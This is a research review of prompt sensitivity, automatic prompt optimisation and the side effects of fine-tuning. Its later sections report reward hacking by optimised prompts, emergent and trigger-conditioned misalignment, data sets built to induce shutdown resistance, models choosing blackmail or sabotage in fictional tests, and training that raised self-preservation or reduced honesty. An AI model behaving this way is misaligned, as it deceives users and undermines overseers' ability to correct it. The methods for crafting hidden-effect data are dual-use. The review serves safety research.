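In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewording a question changes whether a model answers it correctly. A language model wrote the alternative wordings, and other models removed any that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with this check on at least 97% of the pairs they saw. The researchers computed each question's accessibility, the share of its wordings that a model answered correctly. In the median model, success depended on the wording for 55% of questions in TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, for 37% in the general knowledge test MMLU, and for 20–24% in mathematics and tool use.

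Sampling randomness could explain some of the variation in answers between wordings. To measure the difference, Faghih and colleagues asked four models the same question repeatedly in one wording and then in several. Rewording the question changed correctness more often than repeating it did in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen3-8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it differed.

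Accessibility also separates what a model can do from what its users can count on. If k people each phrase a question in their own way, then

$$P(\text{at least one succeeds}) = 1-(1-A)^k,\qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = A^k$$

For a question with A = 0.8 and five people, the probability that at least one succeeds is 99.97%, and the probability that all five succeed is 33%. The average over a whole benchmark can hide this difference. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B have almost the same mean accessibility on MMLU, but Llama-3 is 10.0 points ahead when all five wordings must succeed and 9.3 points behind when one success is enough.

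Sadrieh's experiments on four models suggest that no single wording works best for every input. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example, which means that a phrasing that helps with one input can hurt with another. Sadrieh tried to remove this sensitivity to wording through training. When a model trains on several phrasings of a task at once, the phrasings push 57% of its trainable weights in conflicting directions, and ordinary averaging cancels part of the update. Two methods that resolve these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variation per example in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

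*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) found only small effects from rewording questions, so its conclusion that such models are too unpredictable for clinicians to trust deserves less weight than some other alarming reports. It tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 medical exam questions per condition. The share of valid responses was 98–99% with the original questions, about 96% after medical terms were replaced and 93–95% after sentence structure was changed. Some of the replacements also changed the meaning, as when "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) became "stethoscope".

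### A first-order explanation

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. Let h₀ and h₁ be the activations that two equivalent prompts produce at some layer, and let π(y | h) be the probability of the next token y. For a small change in h, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\approx\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)^{\top}(h_1-h_0)$$

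The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the right-hand side:

$$\left|\Delta\log\pi\right|\lesssim\lVert\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\rVert\cdot\lVert h_1-h_0\rVert$$

The first factor measures how much the output changes when the activations change, and the second measures how far apart the two prompts' activations are. If the gradient has length 0.02 and the distance is 35, the bound is 0.7. Since e^0.7 is about 2, a token with a probability of 0.3 under the first prompt could have any probability from about 0.15 to 0.6 under the second.

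Liu and Chu computed both factors for 11 models with up to 4 billion weights, using 12 templates (the fixed text around a question). In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, unlike an image classifier, whose layers mostly draw pictures of the same class together. Within each family of models, those with a larger average bound also scored higher on an existing measure of sensitivity. Typos moved the activations furthest and paraphrases least, probably because a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens.

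The account describes where sensitivity can arise but explains less well why it does. A high bound allows a large change in the output but doesn't cause one, and a first-order approximation is least reliable when the distance is large. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, which limits the distance between any two to 2, whereas a distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. In a transformer, each layer adds to the residual stream, so distances can grow simply because the vectors get longer. Sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu forced the two activations to be equal at a chosen layer, as expected, because the later layers then start from more similar inputs.

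### How much of the sensitivity is a scoring error

Many older studies scored answers rigidly, for instance by searching for a fixed pattern or comparing the probabilities of the answer letters. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this scoring caused much of the measured sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

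Their own data also show that a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Human annotators graded answers to a sample of questions under all 12 templates, and all 12 grades agreed for only 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, the wording determined whether the answer was right, but gains and losses roughly cancelled out. These changes matter little for comparing two models, but they matter a great deal to someone with a single request. Rigid scoring can't explain every large swing either. In a test in Twi, a language of Ghana, *AfriSyCo* (2026) records a paraphrase that reduced the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose a target answer from 70.8% to 4.2%, although all 48 answers were readable under both wordings.

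Recent commercial models vary less with the prompt, though not uniformly. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts: a bare question, an expert role with a prescribed method, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 was just as stable. But models that answer nearly everything correctly have little room to vary, and the two smallest models, at around 60%, were too erratic for the study to establish that the prompts were equivalent.

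Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions themselves and recorded the largest drop in score within each type of change, averaged over six benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.49 points to noise such as typos and missing words, but only 0.38 to paraphrases. GPT-5, restricted to minimal reasoning, lost 9.32 points to noise and 5.66 to paraphrases. More reasoning may help, but the effect was small in a separate test on Claude, where writing out the reasoning first reduced the average loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), giving models tools raised their accuracy but often made comparisons between them more sensitive to wording, because the wording changed how often some models used the tools.

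All of these tests have right answers, so differently worded prompts for the same question share the same correct answer. Because a request for a certain tone has no right answer, exam scores that stay stable when prompts are reworded are weak evidence that a model's style will be equally stable.

### Revising a prompt by hand

Neither the user nor the model can reliably tell in advance which wording will work. According to *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025), language models can write many variants of a prompt but can't assess which are most effective. Users therefore have to try them, and revision in Vafa and colleagues' image study was largely this kind of trial and error.

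Trial and error can find a good prompt without showing why it works. A user who changes the verb, adds an example and moves the instruction to the end may get a better result without knowing which change caused it. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) lists a poor audit trail and low reproducibility as the weaknesses of manual revision. *The Wording Effect* (2026) notes that automatic methods also search for a better prompt without isolating which property of the wording mattered.

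### Several instructions at once

People often respond to an unwanted change in the output by adding another instruction, which gives the model one more instruction it can fail to follow. If a model followed each of ten instructions 95% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would follow all ten in only about 60% of its answers. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because each instruction affects how the model interprets the others.

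Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *GEPA*. They started with a prompt telling GPT-5 Mini to solve a competition mathematics problem and put the answer at the end in an exact format. They then ran an automatic search for harmless-seeming additions that would lower the score. The prompt that lowered it most included the facts that honey never spoils, that the Nile is over 6,650 kilometres long and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, and most responses ended with the placeholder text from the format instruction instead of a number. The added facts didn't contradict the instructions, and Agrawal and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of these facts with the strict format rule. Because the search was for the worst case, the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary prompts fail this way.

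Conflicting instructions cause a different problem, because ordinary text seldom shows which one should take priority. "Harder to read but no more formal" is a mild case. The two requests are compatible, but the model tends to make text more formal when it makes it harder to read, and explicit instructions did not eliminate this tendency in Chang and colleagues' tests.

### Automatic prompt search

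GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is the program behind the honey example, and its usual purpose is to improve prompts. It needs a set of example tasks, a function that scores each output, and a second language model that rewrites the prompt. For the running request, the tasks could be a few dozen paragraphs, and the score could measure how close each rewrite comes to the desired difficulty and formality. The search runs as follows:

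1. GEPA sets some of the tasks aside for selection and scores the starting prompt on them.
2. It picks a prompt from its pool. A prompt qualifies if it has the best score so far on at least one selection task and no other prompt dominates it, and those that lead on more tasks have a higher chance.
3. It runs this prompt on a small batch of the remaining tasks and collects the outputs, the scores and, where possible, comments such as "difficulty rose as requested, but formality rose by 20 points".
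4. The second model reads all of this and writes a revised prompt.
5. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same batch. If the average score improves, it scores the prompt on all the selection tasks and adds it to the pool.
6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection tasks.

The second step keeps the search from settling on one prompt too early. One prompt may work best on news articles and another on forum posts, and a search that always continued from the prompt with the best average would discard the other prompt and whatever it got right. On four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA's rule gained 12.44 points on average, compared with 6.05 for always continuing from the best prompt.

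Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 45.23 to 54.85 and that of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.03 to 65.22. Qwen3-8B improved by 20 points on questions that require facts from several documents, but only from 36.90 to 38.61 on IFBench, which tests instruction following and is therefore the benchmark closest to controlling a property. GPT-4.1 Mini rose from 47.79 to 52.72 on IFBench.

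Later users report smaller improvements over human-written prompts. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 85.2% to 90.8%, while editing the prompt by hand added 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The GEPA result comes from a single run, and another might have produced a worse prompt. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA improved on a hand-tuned prompt by 1.5 and 2.8 points on two measures, but its prompt was about 4.5 times as long.

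It is less clear how well such prompts transfer to other models. Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, optimised prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 with a variant of GEPA and then used them on three other models. A hand-written prompt did better on both of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tests and on one of GLM 5's, so they conclude that the gains are specific to a model. But all their percentages are multiples of 1/36, which suggests that each test had 36 questions. If so, the hand-written prompt was ahead by only one question in each of the three cases. Agrawal and colleagues found substantial transfer. Prompts optimised on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.00 points, compared with 12.19 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself, although about half of the 9.00-point gain came from a single benchmark. These results suggest that an optimised prompt may work on other models but needs to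 be tested again on each one.

GEPA replaces the user's judgement with a score, so its results are only as good as the score. *HALLMARK* (2026) shows a mild version of this problem, using GEPA to tune a prompt that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to detect invented citations. On new data, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on invented and genuine citations) rose from 0.702 to 0.761. The model wrongly flagged 22.4% of genuine citations, down from 46.8%, but it also caught fewer of the invented ones, 74.6% instead of 87.1%. Whether this is an improvement depends on which error is worse for the user, but the weight given to each error was fixed when the score was chosen, before tuning began.

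In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) gave GEPA deliberately flawed scores. In one task, a model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list every reason its links might be invalid. A grader read the whole response, so honest criticism lowered the score. Across the three tasks, optimisation generally raised the flawed score and lowered the true quality. Biddulph and Carroll had encouraged the rewriting model to look for exploits, so the experiment doesn't show how often GEPA would find them without that encouragement.

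The prompts that exploited a flaw in the score often described the exploit in plain words, which a change to the weights does not do. A search scored by the Flesch-Kincaid grade might produce the instruction "join sentences with semicolons", which a user could read and delete. When Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove such passages, the true quality rose again. In their main experiments, they told this model which exploit to remove, so someone had to identify the flaw first.

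## Fine-tuning: why training one behaviour changes others

Fine-tuning specifies the desired behaviour less explicitly than a prompt does. The developer supplies example answers or a score, and many different changes to the model would fit the examples or raise the score equally well.

### What the two kinds of training optimise

Supervised fine-tuning, or training by imitation, uses a data set D of prompts x with example answers y. It adjusts the weights θ to make those answers more probable, which means minimising the loss

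$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

An example token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to this sum, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1. At each step, the training algorithm moves every adjustable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model writes its own, a scorer gives each one a reward r, and training maximises the average reward:

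$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

Chang and colleagues' training on steering error had this form. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer i is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 for politeness, their advantages are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training makes the first two answers more probable and the last two less probable. The advantage applies to every token of an answer, including tokens unrelated to politeness.

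### Fifty answers that are polite and short

Suppose a developer wants a more polite model and collects fifty polite answers, all of which happen to be short. Nothing in the loss separates the two traits. A toy model with only two adjustable numbers shows the consequence. Let a be its preference for polite answers and b its preference for short ones, both starting at zero, and let every training example set a short polite answer against a long rude one. The probability of the short polite answer is

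$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b)}}$$

The settings (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give P = 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, although the first favours only politeness and the second only brevity. The loss has the same slope in a and b, so training changes both equally and reaches (1, 1). Given a short and a long answer that are equally polite, the trained model picks the short one 73% of the time instead of 50%.

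The developer could prevent this by adding fifty examples that compare a long polite answer with a short rude one. These push b down as hard as the first fifty push it up, so only a grows. But real answers differ in many ways, and a developer can balance only the differences they think of.

Rewarding only politeness can still change other behaviours. If the model's politer answers also tend to be shorter, GRPO makes short answers more likely even though the reward doesn't depend on length. This unwanted link comes from the model's own answers, whereas in imitation training it comes from whoever wrote the examples, so the two kinds of training probably have different side effects even when they target the same trait.

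### Side effects across 24 traits

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested this on 24 traits of character and reasoning, including cooperation, narcissism, risk-taking, certainty and concern for animals. Each trait had 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions, with pairs of reference answers that showed high or low levels of the trait. They also scored every reference answer on all the other traits and replaced questions that mixed several traits. A language model, GPT-5.6-luna, scored the test answers from 0 to 100.

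The researchers raised each trait in four ways: a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), a prompt with eight example answers, supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and GRPO with the judge's score as the reward. They used all four on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They used all but the system prompt on its base version, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, and all but the eight-example prompt on the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. This made 240 runs, one for each combination of trait, method and model. They excluded 24 runs in which the target trait hardly changed.

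To compare changes near the ends of the scale with changes in the middle, they converted each score s to

$$\log\frac{s+0.5}{100.5-s}$$

On this scale, the step from 90 to 99 is almost as large as the step from 50 to 90. They then averaged over the test questions and divided by the trait's standard deviation, so a change of 1 is one standard deviation.

In the median run, the other traits moved on average 0.27 times as far as the intended one. The ratio lay between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method, including system prompts, and for every model. Runs that changed the intended trait more also tended to have larger side effects. If each of the 23 other traits moves 0.27 times as far as the target, their combined change is 0.27 × √23, or 1.3 times the intended change. On Chang and colleagues' measure, that is a side-effect share of 0.79. Some of this is noise, because the average ignores signs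 and each combination ran only once.

Several side effects of supervised fine-tuning were counterintuitive but had the same direction in all three models. Training on cooperative answers raised compliance with requests to harm, sabotage or retaliate against someone by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. It also lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10, and training on rule-based ethics raised it by 0.57.

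### Drift that does not depend on the target

Some of the cooperation result may come from the general effects of fine-tuning rather than from training on cooperation. Hunter and colleagues define "drift" as the average change in a trait when a model is trained on each of the other traits. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 and lowered care for the user by 0.99. The cooperation figures are averages over three models, so one can't simply subtract this drift from them, but almost any training set of this kind might have caused much of the rise in harmful compliance.

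As a check, the researchers trained each model on three data sets that targeted no trait. These runs moved Qwen3.5-9B's traits about half as far as typical side effects did, and mostly in similar directions. Across the 24 traits, these shifts had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the model's base version and the finished assistant. Even a little new training seems to undo some of the training that made the model an assistant.

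Fine-tuning can also pass on traits from the model that wrote the training examples. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers that other models had written without instructions to show any trait. Llama's traits moved towards the writer's when the writer was Qwen3-8B (correlation 0.90) or GPT-4.1 mini (0.71). When the writer was a Nemotron model, the correlation was 0.38, which was no better than chance.

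### How well anyone can predict the side effects

A developer could live with side effects that were predictable. Hunter and colleagues compared several predictions with the side effects they measured after supervised fine-tuning, using rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for an uninformative one:

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
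| A system prompt for the same trait on the same model | 0.58 |
| Drift alone, ignoring which trait the training targeted | 0.58 |
| GRPO for the same trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| Best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, from descriptions of the traits | 0.35 |
| Training on nothing in particular | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |
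| The reverse effect (B on A, to predict A on B) | 0.18 |

The best prediction requires running the same fine-tuning elsewhere first, so it barely counts as a forecast. Trying a system prompt first takes little compute, but it predicts no better than drift, which contains no information about the target. The low figure for GRPO fits the expectation that training on rewards and training on examples produce different unwanted traits. The reverse effect predicted GRPO's side effects fairly well, at 0.56, but was nearly useless for supervised fine-tuning. Training a model to be power-seeking therefore doesn't reliably show which harmless traits would make it more power-seeking if trained.

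The study is limited by its single run per combination and its reliance on one judge for scores, although a second judge mostly agreed with the first (a correlation of 0.92 on 1,200 answers). Hunter and colleagues also acknowledge that no set of examples showed only one trait, so they cannot tell how much of each side effect came from the examples and how much from the model.

### Emergent misalignment

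Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the training data. In the best-known example, from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the training prompts explained that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same in both cases, so the model must also have learned something from the context, perhaps what sort of assistant would slip flaws into a user's program.

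The effect can also be hidden on ordinary prompts. If the insecure code appears in training only after a trigger phrase, the model is misaligned only when a prompt contains that phrase. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) extends this finding to models that developers have tried to repair. Mixing in harmless data, or training the model afterwards to be helpful and honest, reduced misalignment on ordinary test prompts, but prompts with cues from the original training data could still bring it back. The misalignment that returned was broad, including harmful advice, extreme views and deception on unrelated subjects.

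### Thousands of data sets with hidden effects

Researchers found the early examples of such side effects by hand or by accident. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built a program that searches for them. It starts from a target behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or recommending drunk driving, and looks for training data that produce it without appearing to. One of its four search methods works like this:

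1. A language model writes short descriptions of possible data sets, some of them on ordinary subjects such as financial advice.
2. From each description, a language model writes about 150 questions and answers.
3. The program fine-tunes Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on each data set and measures how often the target behaviour appears.
4. Other models judge whether the data look like normal training material and whether a reader could guess the effect.
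5. The program keeps the best descriptions, has a language model edit them, and repeats the process.

Stronger judges that the search had never used then checked the results. Of 9,119 candidate sets, 6,575 still raised their target behaviour above its normal rate. The questions in one of these sets are everyday ones unrelated to distress, but a model trained on them responds to criticism by apologising repeatedly.

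The effects also appeared in models other than the small one. Ye and colleagues trained five others, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on every data set, and 72% of the data sets raised the target behaviour in all five. Of the data sets whose effect none of the three automatic auditors had guessed, 53% raised it in all five.

People did poorly at spotting the effects. Twenty-one machine learning researchers read samples from the data sets and chose from eight behaviours. In 63% of trials they chose one that the data produced, compared with 50% for guessing, which does well because most sets produce several of the eight. A version of GPT-5.6 scored 86%, but many of its correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the sets in the test produced. When only the behaviour the search had targeted counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5%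 for guessing.

The program searched for such data sets, so their number doesn't show how often ordinary data have hidden effects. Many of the effects are small, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. Still, one case suggests that the problem occurs in practice. Ye and colleagues cite a data set on business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After the release, the data set turned out to have made the model less honest.

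### Links that earlier training leaves behind

If examples fit many possible lessons, the model's earlier training must help determine which one it learns. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, tested this by deliberately linking two behaviours. They invented Ducky, a character that explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. They trained models on 1,000 documents about Ducky, such as encyclopedia entries and news stories, mixed with ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 answers that explained science in Ducky's style and never mentioned friendship.

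The models discouraged friendship only after training on both the documents and the science answers. Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more characters, one that liked owls and acacia trees and one that studied quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. Across the three characters and two models (Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B), the untrained behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers.

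The link was specific to the behaviour that the documents described. When Qwen3.5-9B learned from the same documents but later training taught it a similar behaviour instead, such as an interest in chemistry rather than quantum mechanics, the hidden behaviour appeared in at most 10% of answers. Links could also form chains. The researchers added documents about another character that discouraged friendship and recommended whisky. Training in the rubber-duck style then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers to questions that invited it, though no document mentioned both the style and the whisky.

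These results fit Marks, Lindsey and Olah's hypothesis that fine-tuning selects among characters a model learned earlier, and that a character's other habits come along with the one in the examples. Hunter and colleagues consider this partly right. The side effects they found somewhat resembled correlations between human traits, but the hypothesis doesn't explain why training with rewards and training on examples had different side effects for the same trait. Hahm and colleagues' documents also stated the links more bluntly than most real text would. The owl documents, for example, described a preference for owls and acacias as the mark of that character. It is not yet known whether similar links form during a model's first training, where the data is far larger and messier.

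Prompts can activate these links too. A system prompt that asked only for the first behaviour produced the second in 45% to 56% of answers, depending on the character. Without the earlier documents, the same prompts never produced the second behaviour. Developers could therefore use prompts to look for hidden links before they fine-tune, though only for behaviours they think to ask about.

### Later training can erase the lesson

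Once a model behaves as intended, its developer still has to preserve that behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) studies two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to follow a philosophy of impermanence. The training was meant to make the model less inclined to harm others for its own benefit, measured by how often it chose murder or the unauthorised removal of data in fictional scenarios. One version was trained only on example answers, while the other was first trained on documents about the philosophy, a stage known as midtraining.

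Both versions then received further training on generic, harmless questions paired with answers from the original Qwen3-32B. At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, and the midtrained version had lost 39%. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, rose during the same training, so a developer who checked only for capability would have missed this loss. Each curve comes from a single run, so the direction is more reliable than the exact percentages.

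Accuracy had room to rise because the first round of training had damaged it. Claude had written the example answers, and imitating another model's reasoning can harm a model's own. De la Fuente and Conmy reduced this damage by mixing about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers to generic prompts into the roughly 10,000 answers from Claude. The timing proved decisive:

| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA accuracy | Rate of harmful choices |
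|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.40–0.46 |
| Claude's answers only | 0.48 | about 0.02 |
| Claude's answers first, Qwen's own answers afterwards | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Both mixed from the start | 0.69 | 0.04 |

The third row comes from an earlier run, so the comparison with the fourth is not exact, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. The source of the generic answers also seems to matter. When Claude Sonnet answered the same generic prompts, accuracy was only 0.39, though this was a single run and another outside model might have done better.

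### Training on reasons

Anthropic has tried to make the intended lesson clearer by including the reasons for it in the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that sometimes chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of the assistant resisting such temptations in nearly the same situations, but this lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

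Next, they generated new answers under a system prompt that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed that prompt before training. The assistant in these examples still acted correctly, but now explained its values more often. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data (85 million tokens).

A much smaller data set of 3 million tokens did equally well, although it didn't resemble the test. In each example, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Claude had rewritten the answers to agree with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate rose to 19%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on scenarios close to the test had improved the test score without a matching gain elsewhere.

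De la Fuente and Conmy tested the idea on a harmless habit. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics answers that put the final result in a box, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts. The model boxed 10% of these answers. When each training answer began with a sentence stating that the writer always boxes final answers, the share rose to 95%. An unrelated sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", raised it from 10% to 63%, and they have no explanation for this. Some of the benefit of training on reasons may therefore come from something other than the reasons.

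Both experiments measure how far an intended behaviour spreads, not whether other behaviours stay the same. Kutasov and colleagues wanted ethical conduct to appear everywhere. Someone who wants a model to write harder prose may need that change to carry over to new paragraphs without making them more formal, and training on reasons has not yet been tested for this. Even intended behaviours do not yet spread reliably. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

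### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting instead asks for the unwanted trait during training. In the example of the fifty answers, the developer would add "Answer briefly" to every training prompt and leave it out after training. The instruction already makes short answers likely, so training should change the model's default length less. For insecure code, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) gives the example of a system prompt that tells the model it writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful and harmless. The computer security class in Betley and colleagues' experiment probably worked similarly.

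*Conditional misalignment* cites an experiment in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning setting in which the technique reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and notes that the company has begun using it to train Claude. The weakness is that the unwanted behaviour remains tied to the prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant in which the model learned from risky advice under system prompts that announced a kind of quarantine. The trained model gave misaligned answers at a rate of 0.21 under an ordinary prompt, 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine, 0.43 when it mentioned "simulation" and 0.38 when it mentioned "sandbox". Before the training on risky advice, the rate was zero under all of these prompts.

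Banning the inoculation prompt's wording isn't enough to prevent the behaviour from returning, because similarity of wording only partly predicts which prompts bring it back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that a prompt is more likely to bring the behaviour back when it produces activations similar to those of the inoculation prompt. If a model was trained with the prompt "Answer briefly", a user who asks for a short answer gets what they want. But if it was trained on insecure code or risky advice, an innocent phrase could bring back behaviour that the developer believed was gone.

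### Removing a concept during training

Another remedy works on the activations. Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, first look for directions in a model's activations that stand for unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, they remove these directions from every activation h at the chosen layers. For a single direction v of length 1, the formula is

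$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

If a concept is removed from the model during fine-tuning, the model has to fit the examples without using it, so training is unlikely to strengthen it. The concept is restored after training, and the model runs normally. In a test on emergent misalignment, this method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold, and the model still learned the task. The method requires no change to the training data, but someone has to know which concept to remove and find a direction that captures it. Persona vectors, which represent character traits as directions, are one source of candidates.

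A result from Hahm and colleagues suggests that ablating one direction may not be enough to prevent a linked behaviour. They steered a model towards the first of two linked behaviours, after subtracting from the steering vector whatever it shared with the direction for the second. At the most effective settings, the second behaviour still appeared in 60% to 80% of answers, depending on the character. Because they used steering rather than fine-tuning, this is only indirect evidence about concept ablation. When they trained the model beforehand to avoid the second behaviour, fine-tuning on the first produced the second in none of the answers. However, they knew which behaviour to suppress because they had planted it themselves.

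## Conditional generation and guided decoding

Fine-tuning on formal prose makes a model more formal by default, but a user who wants half that formality still has to prompt for it. Conditional generation trains the model on text labelled with many levels of formality, so that the user can pick one later. Guided decoding usually leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the probabilities of the next token.

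### Control codes and attribute scores

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a language model with 1.63 billion weights on 140 GB of text. Every training sequence began with a control code, a token naming its source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or a section of the discussion site Reddit. The loss is the usual one with the code c as an added condition:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)$$

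The model learns to use the code during training because the code helps it predict the text. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a scene of terror under the code Horror and a four-star product review under the code Reviews.

Source labels take almost no effort to collect, but each one stands for everything that distinguishes its source. The Wikipedia code sets subject, layout and formality together, and no code stands for prose that is difficult but informal. CTRL controlled even broad subjects only loosely. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, tested 12 control methods on the same prompts with the same automatic scorers. CTRL's texts matched the requested topic, one of four, 41% of the time. Only 8.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with at least 59% for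 every other method in the topic test. Its decoding rule probably explains much of this repetition, since Keskar and colleagues recommend nearly always picking the most likely token.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, replaced source labels with scores, in four steps:

1. They trained a model on human ratings to predict seven scores for a response, including quality, humour, creativity and toxicity, each from 0 to 9.
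2. This model scored further collections of conversations.
3. They fine-tuned a language model to write each response from its prompt and its scores.
4. The new model wrote responses with quality set to 9. The predictor scored them, and a second round of fine-tuning used the scores that they had actually earned.

With GPT-4 as judge, the larger SteerLM model scored 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's total on 80 prompts. Every prompt requested scores of 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for all other attributes, so the result shows that the model wrote good answers but doesn't show whether a request for humour at 6 produces humour at 6. Later papers disagree about how well SteerLM matches requested scores. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) reports that SteerLM has excellent calibration, but that methods for one attribute rarely extend to two. *HelpSteer2* (2024) says that nothing in the original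 training explicitly enforces the requested scores. Its revised version samples several responses and trains the model towards those that a scorer rates closest to the request.

### A separate input for the property

A control code sits in the same stream as the text, so later text can work against it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the problem with a property that has only two values, Wikipedia or Reddit as the source of the text. If s is the text so far and y is the next token, then

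$$P(y\mid s)=P(y\mid s,\text{Wikipedia})\,P(\text{Wikipedia}\mid s)+P(y\mid s,\text{Reddit})\,P(\text{Reddit}\mid s)$$

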